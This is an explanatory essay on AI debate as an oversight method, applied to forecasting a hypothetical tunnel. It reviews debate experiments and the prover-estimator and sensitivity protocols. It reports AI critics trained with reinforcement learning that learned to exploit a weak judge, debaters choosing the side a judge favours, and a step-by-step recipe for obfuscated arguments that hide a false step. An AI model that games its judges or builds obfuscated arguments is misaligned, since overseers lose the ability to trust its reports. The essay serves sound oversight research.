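Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, who cited factors such as motive and opportunity. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might not produce the same gain, since some stories may have had clearer clues. For the tunnel, the closest thing to physical evidence would be money spent and ground surveyed, while a minister's enthusiasm would be closer to motive. The comparison is limited because, unlike a past crime, a decision to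 dig in 2037 hasn't left any traces yet.

### Training the debaters to win

The experiments described so far tested debaters that had not trained against the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to win debates, without using the right answers as a training signal, raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain.

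Reinforcement learning can also teach debaters to exploit the judge. This happened in a set of July 2026 training runs on competition mathematics, even as the answers improved. One copy of a Qwen model proposed solutions, another criticised them, and a smaller Llama model judged them. The solutions became more accurate than those of a proposer trained without a critic, though less accurate than those of a model trained on the right answers.

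But in the version with two turns for the critic, the judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps of 512 debates each, because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. It often agreed with the solution in its first turn and attacked it in its second, when the proposer could no longer reply. Each set-up had only one run, so the comparison between them is tentative.

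In their own mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge led to faster exploitation, but that adding a round of debate could compensate. Extra rounds may help less with forecasts. If a critic calls a correct proof incomplete, a good enough judge can see that the critic is wrong. With a forecast, though, the critic can truthfully say that Alice hasn't proved her 40%, or any other number she might give. If that objection wins debates, training will reward the critic for making it every time, and Alice can't answer it by choosing a better number.

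*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* was motivated by a similar worry, that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

### Questions that nobody has settled

There appears to be no published experiment in which AI debaters argued before a judge over forecasts that had not yet resolved.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on questions without known answers, namely moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Their initial pool of 300 questions included whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, which is partly a forecast. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The four models then debated in every pairing,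 with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

Before some debates, models chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with them. They tended to choose the side this judge would favour over the one they had supported earlier. Likewise, a debater that knows its judge is optimistic about technology might forecast an early date because the judge is more likely to accept it.

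The models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed before. This helps the judge if that view is accurate, but the questions had no right answers, so Carro and colleagues couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy. On a forecast for 2050, the same effect would pass the model's existing opinion on to the judge, whether or not that opinion was sound. A second AI judge, however, gave higher quality ratings to the arguments that models made against their own views.

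When the debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured the second speaker, but the people judging the detective stories seemed to favour the first. Forecasting debates would need to run in both orders, or have both sides write at the same time.

### From a story to a forecast

Much of a forecast about the tunnel resembles a hidden story, because the treaties, budgets and construction records are too long for the judge to read, so Alice and Bob would quote from them. Michael and colleagues' results suggest that a judge could learn a good deal about these records from a small part of them, provided both debaters know them well.

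But each story contained enough evidence to settle the question. Michael and colleagues chose questions on which every reader with unlimited time had picked the same answer. The stronger judge in the fictional-country experiment made no mistakes when given enough questions, but a judge of a forecast could still be wrong after any number of questions about present records. Carlsmith's reviewers all had the same report and still disagreed widely.

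Suppose the judge confirms that the study agreement exists, neither budget has money for digging, and Alice's count of past tunnels is complete. Alice still says a treaty would give digging a 40% chance of starting by 2037, and Bob says 60%. With Alice's other two numbers unchanged, her estimate gives a forecast of 10% and Bob's gives 15%, and both debaters can cite the same verified facts.

The judge also learns less from an opponent's failure to refute a claim. In the story debates, if Bob had read the text and couldn't contradict Alice, she was probably right, because a false claim would usually conflict with some passage he could quote. But her 40% estimate could be wrong without any passage contradicting it, so Bob's failure to refute it would be weak evidence that it is right, even if he is a very good debater.

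Researchers could test part of this now by having debaters quote from documents published before a set date and argue over questions that resolve a few months later. A judge who can't read the documents would give a probability for each question. Once the questions resolve, researchers could compare this judge's Brier score with that of a judge who had the same quotations but no debate. The comparison would show whether arguing about conditional steps makes forecasts more accurate than the verified facts alone do over a few months, though not over 25 years.

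## The 2020 physics debates and the hidden false step

In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI studied debates about physics questions. Their judges could read the whole question but didn't know the subject, whereas the judge in the debates about hidden stories could have understood the text but wasn't allowed to read it. The team found that a debater can defend a false answer with a long argument in which nobody, including that debater, can find the false step.

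### Physics questions for lay judges

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but easily mislead people. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. In each debate, one person defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

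Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject. So the team split the debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four sub-claims, in no more than 250 characters, and objected to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and they repeated this until the dispute was very narrow. The judge decided only the last round, and its winner won the debate.

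This made ambiguous wording more useful to a dishonest debater. In one debate, the dishonest side said that water would spill over because the iceberg's displacement increases as air escapes from it. They used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when they defended the increase, and the ice plus the air when they defended the spill. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when the debater made the original statement. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be useful later. With people, the team had to approximate this. In the tunnel debate, cross-examination would make Bob choose one meaning of "treaty". Without it, he could use the word for any agreement when he argues that the governments will sign one, and for a binding commitment when he argues that digging will follow.

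Many of the first judges, hired online, were inattentive. Later judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would be hard for them. In August 2020 Barnes also advertised for people skilled at deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters.

The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what they do but none of the debaters could explain why. They didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that people have seen something happen.

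### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

Barnes once argued both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. It seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

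Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this an obfuscated argument. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors are extremely hard to find. Suppose Alice correctly says that the number has smaller factors, and cites a test that proves this without finding them. Bob says it has none, and offers two sub-claims, that no factor is smaller than some number X and that no factor is larger. At least one of these is false, but Alice can't tell which unless she finds the factors. If she disputes a true one, she loses. Bob can also claim that Alice's proof contains a mistake that he can't locate.

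Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would be a problem in practice. Alice might convince the judge that a mistake in her proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048, so Bob's failure to find one counts in her favour. They worried more about the physics arguments, which had no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest sides.

Their recipe for building an obfuscated argument has four steps:

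1. Choose a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support your answer if everyone assumed it.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Do the same again for whichever of these two claims your opponent disputes.

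If the answer is wrong, at least one of the two claims in step 3 is false, but the opponent can do little better than choose between them at random. An opponent who picks a true claim can't find the error by pursuing it, because the dishonest debater is now defending a true claim.

### Four leaves, one of them false

Barnes and Christiano show how this works with a small example in formal logic. Bob has to defend a false claim, F. He picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, each with a 50% chance of being true. "P ⇒ Q" means "if P, then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false.

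Bob supports F with two claims, A and A ⇒ F. He then supports each of those with two more:

- For A, he claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- For A ⇒ F, he claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

These last four claims are the leaves of the argument, meaning that nobody breaks them up further. If all four were true, F would follow. Since F is false, at least one leaf must be false, and exactly one always is.

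| Which statements are true | The false leaf | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A | 25% |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | 25% |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | 25% |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | 25% |

In the second row, A and B are both false. B ⇒ A is true because B is false. The second leaf is then an implication from a true statement to A, so it is false. Both leaves about C end in A ⇒ F, which is true because A is false, so both leaves are true.

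Alice is certain that F is false, yet each leaf has a 75% chance of being true. Bob can keep splitting for as long as he likes. Each new level doubles the number of leaves, but only one of them is false, so after ten levels any given leaf has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) restates the problem in terms of the amount of computation required. Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, and each of those on 100 smaller ones. An opponent who can recognise the bad step at each level has to look through only 200 steps, but one who can't may have to go through all 10,000, in which case the debate saves no work.

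### Honest arguments look much the same

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long and complicated, because honest ones can be too. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of the honest arguments for two of their questions. With less than half of each tree expanded, there were already around 30 claims. The largest disagreement about any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

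If an argument has 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being right (0.96³⁰). If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, that chance is 97%. To tell the two arguments apart, the judge would have to distinguish a one-in-25 chance of error at each step from a one-in-1,000 chance, in a subject they don't know.

An honest debater may also have to give an argument that differs from their real reasons. Physicists use shortcuts they trust from experience, and in a debate they must either justify the shortcuts or lay out the longer argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they could support with a written argument that a layperson could check step by step. The specialists who spent about a minute on each country when forecasting nuclear proliferation may have been in this position.

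Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could build hard-to-distinguish arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They gave worked examples but did not measure how often such arguments fooled judges. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works, but had written a number of these arguments and looked them over. She said she might notice something fishy in an argument about mechanics but would have no idea what to expect in quantum physics. Even so, she was pessimistic and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

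### Scoring and conditioning

The team added two rules for sub-claims that come with probabilities, and both are relevant to forecasts.

One change is to how debaters earn their reward. Suppose the honest probability for a sub-claim is 98%, but the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Over a chain of ten steps, the same exaggeration would turn an 82% forecast (0.98¹⁰) into 99.9%.

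Barnes and Christiano instead used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters can expect the best score by stating the probability they believe. With a logarithmic score, measured in bits, the dishonest debater's average advantage is

0.98 × log₂(0.9999 ÷ 0.98) + 0.02 × log₂(0.0001 ÷ 0.02)

= 0.98 × 0.029 − 0.02 × 7.64

= −0.12 bits

The 98 small gains don't make up for two very large losses. This only works if training maximises the average score rather than the number of wins.

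The rule is much weaker against small errors. If the right probability is 0.80 and a debater says 0.75, the average penalty is 0.01 bits, about a twelfth as much, which is too small to distinguish from luck over a few debates.

Until a forecast resolves, it can be scored only against the judge's own opinion, which gives debaters an incentive to predict what the judge will think. If the judge settles on a 50% chance that digging follows a treaty, Alice's forecast of 40% and Bob's of 60% get the same score, regardless of which is closer to the truth.

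The other rule, conditioning, has Alice answer each of Bob's questions on the assumption that his earlier answers were correct. Suppose Bob argues that A and B are both true and together prove his answer. Alice knows they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If she gives each a 50% chance, Bob seems to have a 25% chance of being right. With conditioning, she can say 50% for A and 0% for B given A, which multiply to zero.

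For the four leaves in the logic example, Alice's probabilities, each conditional on the earlier leaves being true, would be 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0. Multiplying four unconditional 75% estimates would instead give Bob's false claim a 32% chance. A forecast built from a chain of steps also needs each probability to be conditional on the earlier steps, which Yudkowsky thought was missing from Silver's forecast. But conditioning doesn't help Alice persuade anyone, because the fourth leaf looks as plausible as the first, and she can defend her 0% only by arguing that Bob's conclusion is false, which is what the debate is about.

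### A ten-step forecast built by the recipe

The steps and numbers in this example are invented. Alice and Bob are copies of one model, which has learned from thousands of stalled projects that trains have only a 10% chance of running through the tunnel by 2050. The model can't predict which of the ten steps will stall the project, so it divides the remaining 90% equally among them, giving each step a 9% chance of being the one where the project stops.

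| Step | Honest probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| 1. The governments sign a treaty | 91% |
| 2. Both parliaments ratify it | 90% |
| 3. Surveyors find a usable route | 89% |
| 4. Both governments commit the money | 88% |
| 5. A builder signs the contract | 86% |
| 6. Digging starts | 84% |
| 7. The tunnel is half dug | 80% |
| 8. The two ends meet | 76% |
| 9. The track and safety systems pass their tests | 68% |
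| 10. Trains run by 2050 | 53% |

Bob has to argue that trains will run. Following the recipe, he picks "a builder will sign the contract" as his sub-claim. The contract must be signed for trains to run, and there is a 50% chance it will be signed if they won't. He then claims that a builder will sign and that, if one does, trains will run by 2050. If the project fails, exactly one of these claims is false, and Alice has to guess which. Bob splits the one she chooses, and they continue until they reach a single step. If trains don't run, there is a 90% chance that a different step failed.

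In one way, Alice is worse off than the honest debater in physics. Even if she guesses the right step, the judge can't see the failure, because it hasn't happened yet. She can only argue that 91% is a better estimate than Bob's.

### One false step or many small errors

Someone in 2050 would see that one step in Bob's chain failed, but judged from today, every probability he gave was too high. A debate would go wrong for a different reason in each case.

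The physics debates revealed that when one false step is hidden among true ones, the honest debater doesn't know where to point. A competent judge could see the mistake if the debater happened to choose the right step. A different problem arises when many steps are each slightly off. The honest debater can then point to any of them, but the judge can't tell that 0.75 should have been 0.80. The physics debates didn't test this second problem, and neither of the team's two reports describes an experiment that did. The closest evidence comes from the leaves where the honest and dishonest debaters were only a few percentage points apart, which suggests that judges would struggle even on questions with a definite answer.

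Barnes and colleagues worked out a theoretical example in which the error starts out evenly spread. The debaters must count how many numbers in a long list have some property. They can count short stretches exactly but can only estimate long ones, though they happen to know the true total for this list. Suppose the true total is 10,000 and Bob claims 10,064. He splits the list in two and gives a count for each half that is about 32 too high, a difference too small for Alice's estimates to reveal. She picks a half, and he splits it again, dividing its error between the two parts.

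After six splits, the count for the stretch they are arguing about is off by about one. An error in a count can't be smaller than that, so each further split leaves it in one half or the other, and Alice has to guess which. After four more splits, the spread-out error has become about 64 false claims hidden among 1,024 stretches, and she has roughly a one-in-16 chance of ending up at one of them. Probabilities have no smallest possible error, so with them Bob could keep dividing his exaggeration among more steps until no step contained anything a judge would call a mistake.

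### Small or robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if someone choosing steps at random would be likely to find a flaw. This is possible if the argument is small, or so robust that its conclusion is wrong only when many steps are. Suppose an argument has 1,000 leaves, and its conclusion fails only if at least 250 of them are false. If the conclusion is wrong, eleven random checks have about a 96% chance of finding a false leaf. If the conclusion can fail because of a single false leaf, eleven checks have about a 1% chance of finding it. Later protocols build on the robust case, including those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026).

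Bob's tunnel forecast isn't robust, because one failed step would stop the trains. Its ten steps make it small enough for a judge to check in full, but each step depends on further claims about budgets, politicians and rock. With 100 such claims per step, the judge would have 1,000 leaves to check. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

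Readers of the post raised several objections, and one reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance so that each could quote the other's unsupported sentences. The reply was that this is a good idea and close to how debate would probably work in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full. A ten-step forecast might be short enough if the debaters can agree on how much supporting evidence to include.

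Another reader asked whether the problem is specific to physics, and whether other experts would find the flaws if they saw the transcripts. Barnes and Christiano hadn't tested this systematically. According to the reply, people may not be naturally good at constructing such arguments but AI models might be, so experiments with people could understate the danger.

The same reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated, which the researchers also saw as the obvious next step. That claim could be hard to defend to a layperson, because the honest debater's only reason may be that, after many physics problems, one approach feels messy and another feels clean. Alice would have the same difficulty if she told the judge that Bob's ten steps resemble the plans of projects that stalled, though she could offer to count such plans if someone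 had kept records of them.

Another objection was that most real disputes aren't about a hidden mistake. People with opposing worldviews each hold beliefs that reinforce one another, so they would never agree on whether each step is valid. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics and concerned participants, who understood each other's arguments but barely changed their minds. It is less of a problem when the two debaters are copies of one model and share its beliefs. But the judge may have a worldview that neither debater shares, and would apply it when judging every leaf.

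## Two protocols that test how much an answer depends on each step

In the physics debates, honest debaters could know that an argument was wrong and still lose because they couldn't find the false step. Two later protocols, or sets of rules for a debate, let them win without finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol this October. Both protocols work only when a conclusion can still hold despite some errors in its sub-claims. Both papers consist of proofs, with no experiments on AI models.

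### Prover-estimator debate

In this protocol Alice, the prover, argues for an answer to a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the main claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims, which combine by an agreed rule such as "all must hold".
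3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The judge works out what these probabilities imply for the main claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier number. Alice gains the difference if it lies in the direction she predicted and loses it if it lies in the other. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
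6. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining claim directly and compares Bob's number with that answer.

Suppose the question is whether at least two of three rock samples from the tunnel's route contain chalk, and Alice knows that all three do. Bob says 40%, and Alice says this is too low. Bob then gives each sample an independent 50% chance, which implies a 50% chance that at least two contain chalk. His two answers differ by 10 percentage points in the direction Alice predicted, so she gains. She picks one sample and says that 50% is also too low. The judge reads the laboratory report and finds that the sample contains chalk, so Bob's estimate was 50 points too low.

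Now suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten sub-claims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the 2020 rules, Bob had to point to the false one and would usually miss. Here he can say that each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true and that there is no chance that all ten are. These numbers fit together, and they imply 0% for the main claim. Alice must now say where Bob is wrong. If she picks a sub-claim at random and calls 90% too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time, so her average gain is

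0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

She also gains nothing on average by saying the number is too high. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare Bob to someone reviewing a program written as one giant function, who can be fairly sure that it has bugs without knowing where they are.

This depends on Alice knowing no more than Bob. When a reader of the post asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar models. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could steer the debate through arguments Bob couldn't handle.

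### Why an argument has to be stable

Bob can give the same answers when Alice is honest. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, so the right probability for the main claim is 100%. Bob says 0%. He says that exactly one sub-claim is false but he can't tell which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. His numbers are consistent, and each sub-claim's probability is only 10 points too low. When the judge confirms the sub-claim that Alice picks, Bob loses 10 points, even though his answer on the main claim was off by 100. With a hundred sub-claims, he would lose only one point.

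Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each sub-claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. In the ten-step example, errors of 10 points changed the conclusion by 100 points, so ρ is 10.

The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next, so that Bob can't gain by lying early and telling the truth later. Suppose ρ is 4, there is one round of sub-claims before the judge's answer, and Bob gives Alice's claim a 60% probability when it is in fact true. The judge's answer counts in full, the comparison before it counts a quarter as much, and Bob's opening probability counts a sixteenth as much.

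Bob saves 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5 points at the start by understating the claim by 40 points. Because ρ is 4, he must be at least 10 points off on some sub-claim to stay consistent. Alice picks that sub-claim, the judge answers it, and Bob loses 10 points, for a net loss of 7.5. If he is only 5 points off on the sub-claims, they imply at least 80% for the main claim. He then loses at least (80 − 60) ÷ 4 = 5 points in the comparison and another 5 when the judge answers, so his net loss is again at least 7.5.

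### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for an honest Alice and one for Bob. If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected reward over d rounds of sub-claims is at least

1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. In the other direction, for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a reply by Bob that holds her average reward to about

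(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1)

plus a small amount that he can reduce by computing more. An Alice who gives wrong answers to 10% of questions therefore loses about 10% of what she could have earned. Bob's guarantee doesn't need stability. An unstable argument can prevent a true answer from winning, but it can't make false answers pay.

The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong. Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

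The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to build one. It constructs his strategy through a series of corrections, each of which requires the right answers, and those are unavailable for the questions debate is meant for. The strategy also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, because Bob has to represent every combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹.

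### The 2026 correction

The 2025 version defined stability with *conditional* probabilities, the chance that each sub-claim is true given the answers to the earlier ones. The July 2026 revision corrects this by limiting the change in each sub-claim's *marginal* probability, its overall chance of being true. This change matters when sub-claims can be wrong together.

Suppose 66 of 99 reports support a conclusion that needs a majority. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each report has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of errors in the earlier ones, the chance of 17 or more errors is at most about one in 5,000. This is the worst case that the old definition considered.

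The new definition also allows errors to arrive in groups. There could be a 39% chance that some group of 17 reports is wrong, with every group equally likely. Each report would still be wrong only 10% of the time:

0.39 × 17 ÷ 66 = 0.10

So the same 10-point error in each sub-claim can change the conclusion by 39 points instead of 0.02 points. Reports often share mistakes, for example when they cite the same faulty survey.

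The correction also means that ρ can't be less than 1 for any argument whose conclusion could change, since all the sub-claims that matter might fail together. The main 2025 theorem had required errors to halve at each level.

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the proof in the 2025 version, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. She pointed out that the definition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as one where every step must be correct. Rejecting every suspicious argument keeps out the false ones, but Barnes had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. She also wondered whether the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have made their arguments more stable with more independent lines of evidence.

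The corrected definition allows chains. A chain of q steps has a ρ of q, so an honest Alice can still win, but her guaranteed reward is tiny. The reward is 1/64 when ρ is 4, but with ten steps at each of two levels it falls to 1/1,000, which would be hard to learn from.

### Objecting to sensitivity, or sampling a sub-claim

Li and colleagues start from the same idea but replace the probabilities and the growing rewards with simpler rules:

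1. Alice answers the main question, breaks it into sub-claims and answers each of them. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to her main answer.
2. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
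4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has wrongly counted as support. Bob picks at random from the two-thirds, so his chance of picking a wrong one is at least

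(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper would overturn it. Bob might have to check all 50, so he would object to the argument instead. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends so heavily on one piece of evidence when each piece needs a fallible human judgment.

Their measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, applies to any rule. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims where reversing all of Alice's answers would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is the same number as in the corrected definition of stability.

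With 66 supporting papers out of 99, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. The best weight for each of the 66 is 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the share of supporting papers stays at two-thirds, ρ approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. With 50 supporting papers, each is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

### How often Bob catches a false answer

Suppose Alice's main answer is wrong. Since her sub-answers lead to it, some of them must be wrong too. Replacing exactly those with the right answers would correct the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block and weigh at least 1. The weights add up to no more than ρ. Bob picks each sub-claim in proportion to its weight, so

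chance of picking a wrong sub-answer ≥ 1/ρ

Alice must then defend that wrong sub-answer, and the same reasoning applies again. After d rounds, the chance that the judge faces a question she has answered wrongly is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d)

Obfuscation doesn't help Alice here because Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together and doesn't have to know which answer is wrong.

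Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it learns about the judge's views only by asking questions. Suppose a checker sees the whole tree of sub-claims, has an honest Bob's help and can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. However it spreads its questions, it is unlikely to ask about some sensitive set of final sub-claims. Changing the answers in that set would reverse the conclusion, and the checker would notice only if it asked about one of them. To be right at least 99% of the time whether or not those answers are changed, it needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions.

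The table compares two arguments with three levels of sub-claims. Each debate uses one question to the judge.

| Rule at each level | ρ | Chance of a catch in one debate | Debates for a 99% chance | Fewest questions under any protocol | Final sub-claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 must hold, and Alice says 66 do | 3.9 | At least 1 in 59 | 268 | 58 | 970,299 |
| All ten must hold | 10 | At least 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 980 | 1,000 |

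For the majority rule, 268 debates can replace nearly a million checks. For the chain, sampling takes more work than asking the judge about all 1,000 final sub-claims, because Bob may pick the same one many times. Even the best possible protocol would save only 20 questions.

This protocol's guarantee holds for every question, while prover-estimator debate's holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

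### Chains, votes and alternative routes

Neither paper discusses long-range forecasts, so applying their definitions to the tunnel debate is an untested inference. If we assume for now that the judge could answer every sub-claim, the agreed rule and Alice's answer determine ρ.

| Rule | Alice's answer | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps must happen | Yes, all ten will | 10 |
| All ten steps must happen | No, and she names a step that will fail | 1 |
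| Any one of ten routes is enough | Yes, and she names a route that will work | 1 |
| Any one of ten routes is enough | No, all ten will fail | 10 |
| Most of 99 lines of evidence must hold | Yes, 50 do | 50 |
| Most of 99 lines of evidence must hold | Yes, 66 do | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 lines of evidence must hold | Yes, all 99 do | 2.0 |

Under the "all must happen" rule, refuting a forecast is easier than defending it. If Alice says that trains won't run because the two parliaments won't ratify the treaty, Bob puts all the weight on ratification and the debate moves directly to that claim. If she says that trains will run, an error could be in any of ten places. With a limit of 4 on ρ, Bob can object and Alice loses, even if she is right.

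Alternative routes reverse this. A debater who expects a tunnel has to defend only one route, such as a private company digging without a treaty, while a debater who expects no tunnel has to show that every route is closed. The choice between listing steps and listing routes therefore affects which debater has the harder job, as it did in the dispute over Carlsmith's premises.

The low ρ for a refutation helps only a debater who knows which step will fail. In the earlier example of a ten-step project equally likely to stall at any step, Alice could be 90% sure that the answer was "no", but any step she named would have a 91% chance of being the wrong one. Both protocols require an honest Alice to know the answers to her own sub-claims.

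Bob's objection may also be unfair to Alice. When she relies on 50 papers out of 99, she could perhaps have found an argument that depends less on each paper. But a tunnel needs a treaty, money, a builder and a finished dig, so the forecast will be sensitive to each of these steps however she writes the argument.

The evidence for each step can be more robust than the chain of steps. Suppose Alice supports each of the ten steps with 99 pieces of evidence and says that 66 of them hold. The two levels then have sensitivities of 10 and 3.9, so Bob's chance of catching an error in one debate is at least 1 in 39. About 177 debates would give him a 99% chance, while checking every piece of evidence would take 990 checks. This works only if the evidence for a step settles whether the step will happen.

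If a debater loses because her argument is too sensitive, the judge shouldn't treat the loss as evidence for the opposite forecast. Suppose Alice loses this way with a ten-step case for the tunnel. The judge has learned how her argument is built, but nothing about whether trains will run. She might also have lost if she had argued for "no".

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because prover-estimator debate gives no answer to unstable questions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company, with prover-estimator debate as the main example. One of its claims is that small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims won't change the final answer. They left the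 evidence box for this claim blank because they weren't yet sure how to support it. They list removing the need for stability as an open problem, and they want experiments on whether instability is a problem in practice.

For research questions, the size of the drawback depends on how many are unstable. A project like the tunnel depends on a long sequence of events, so a protocol that rejects chains would often give no forecast.

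### Errors in small probabilities

Both protocols settle yes-or-no questions. Alice's 10% and Bob's 18% for the tunnel both mean "probably not", so the debaters would have to argue about a question such as whether the chance is at least 15%.

Stability also limits errors as measured in percentage points, so an error within the limit can still matter a great deal when the probability is small. The table shows the effect when a debater understates the probability of each of ten conditional steps by five points.

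| Right number for each step | Stated number | Right answer | Stated answer | Difference | Right answer ÷ stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 100% | 59.9% | 40.1 points | 1.7 |
| 90% | 85% | 34.9% | 19.7% | 15.2 points | 1.8 |
| 80% | 75% | 10.7% | 5.6% | 5.1 points | 1.9 |

In the last row, the stated answer is about half the right one, but the argument looks stable because the answer is off by hardly more percentage points than each step. The rewards in prover-estimator debate also depend on differences in points, so Bob would lose little by giving 5.6% instead of 10.7%. For a decision about flood insurance or a risk of catastrophe, a factor of two could matter as much as it would for a more likely event.

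This is the accumulated error that made Silver's kind of forecast hard to check, and a low ρ doesn't rule it out. To catch it, debaters could be scored on the logarithm of their probabilities, as in the rule Barnes and Christiano used. Neither theorem covers that change, and computing the score would still require an answer to compare the probabilities with.

### Sub-claims that the judge can't answer

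The theorems assume that the judge can answer every final sub-claim. Li and colleagues model the judge as an oracle, a source that answers yes or no to any question, and define a correct final answer as the one the oracle gives. The sub-claim "The study agreement exists" fits this model well, but a sub-claim about 2040 doesn't.

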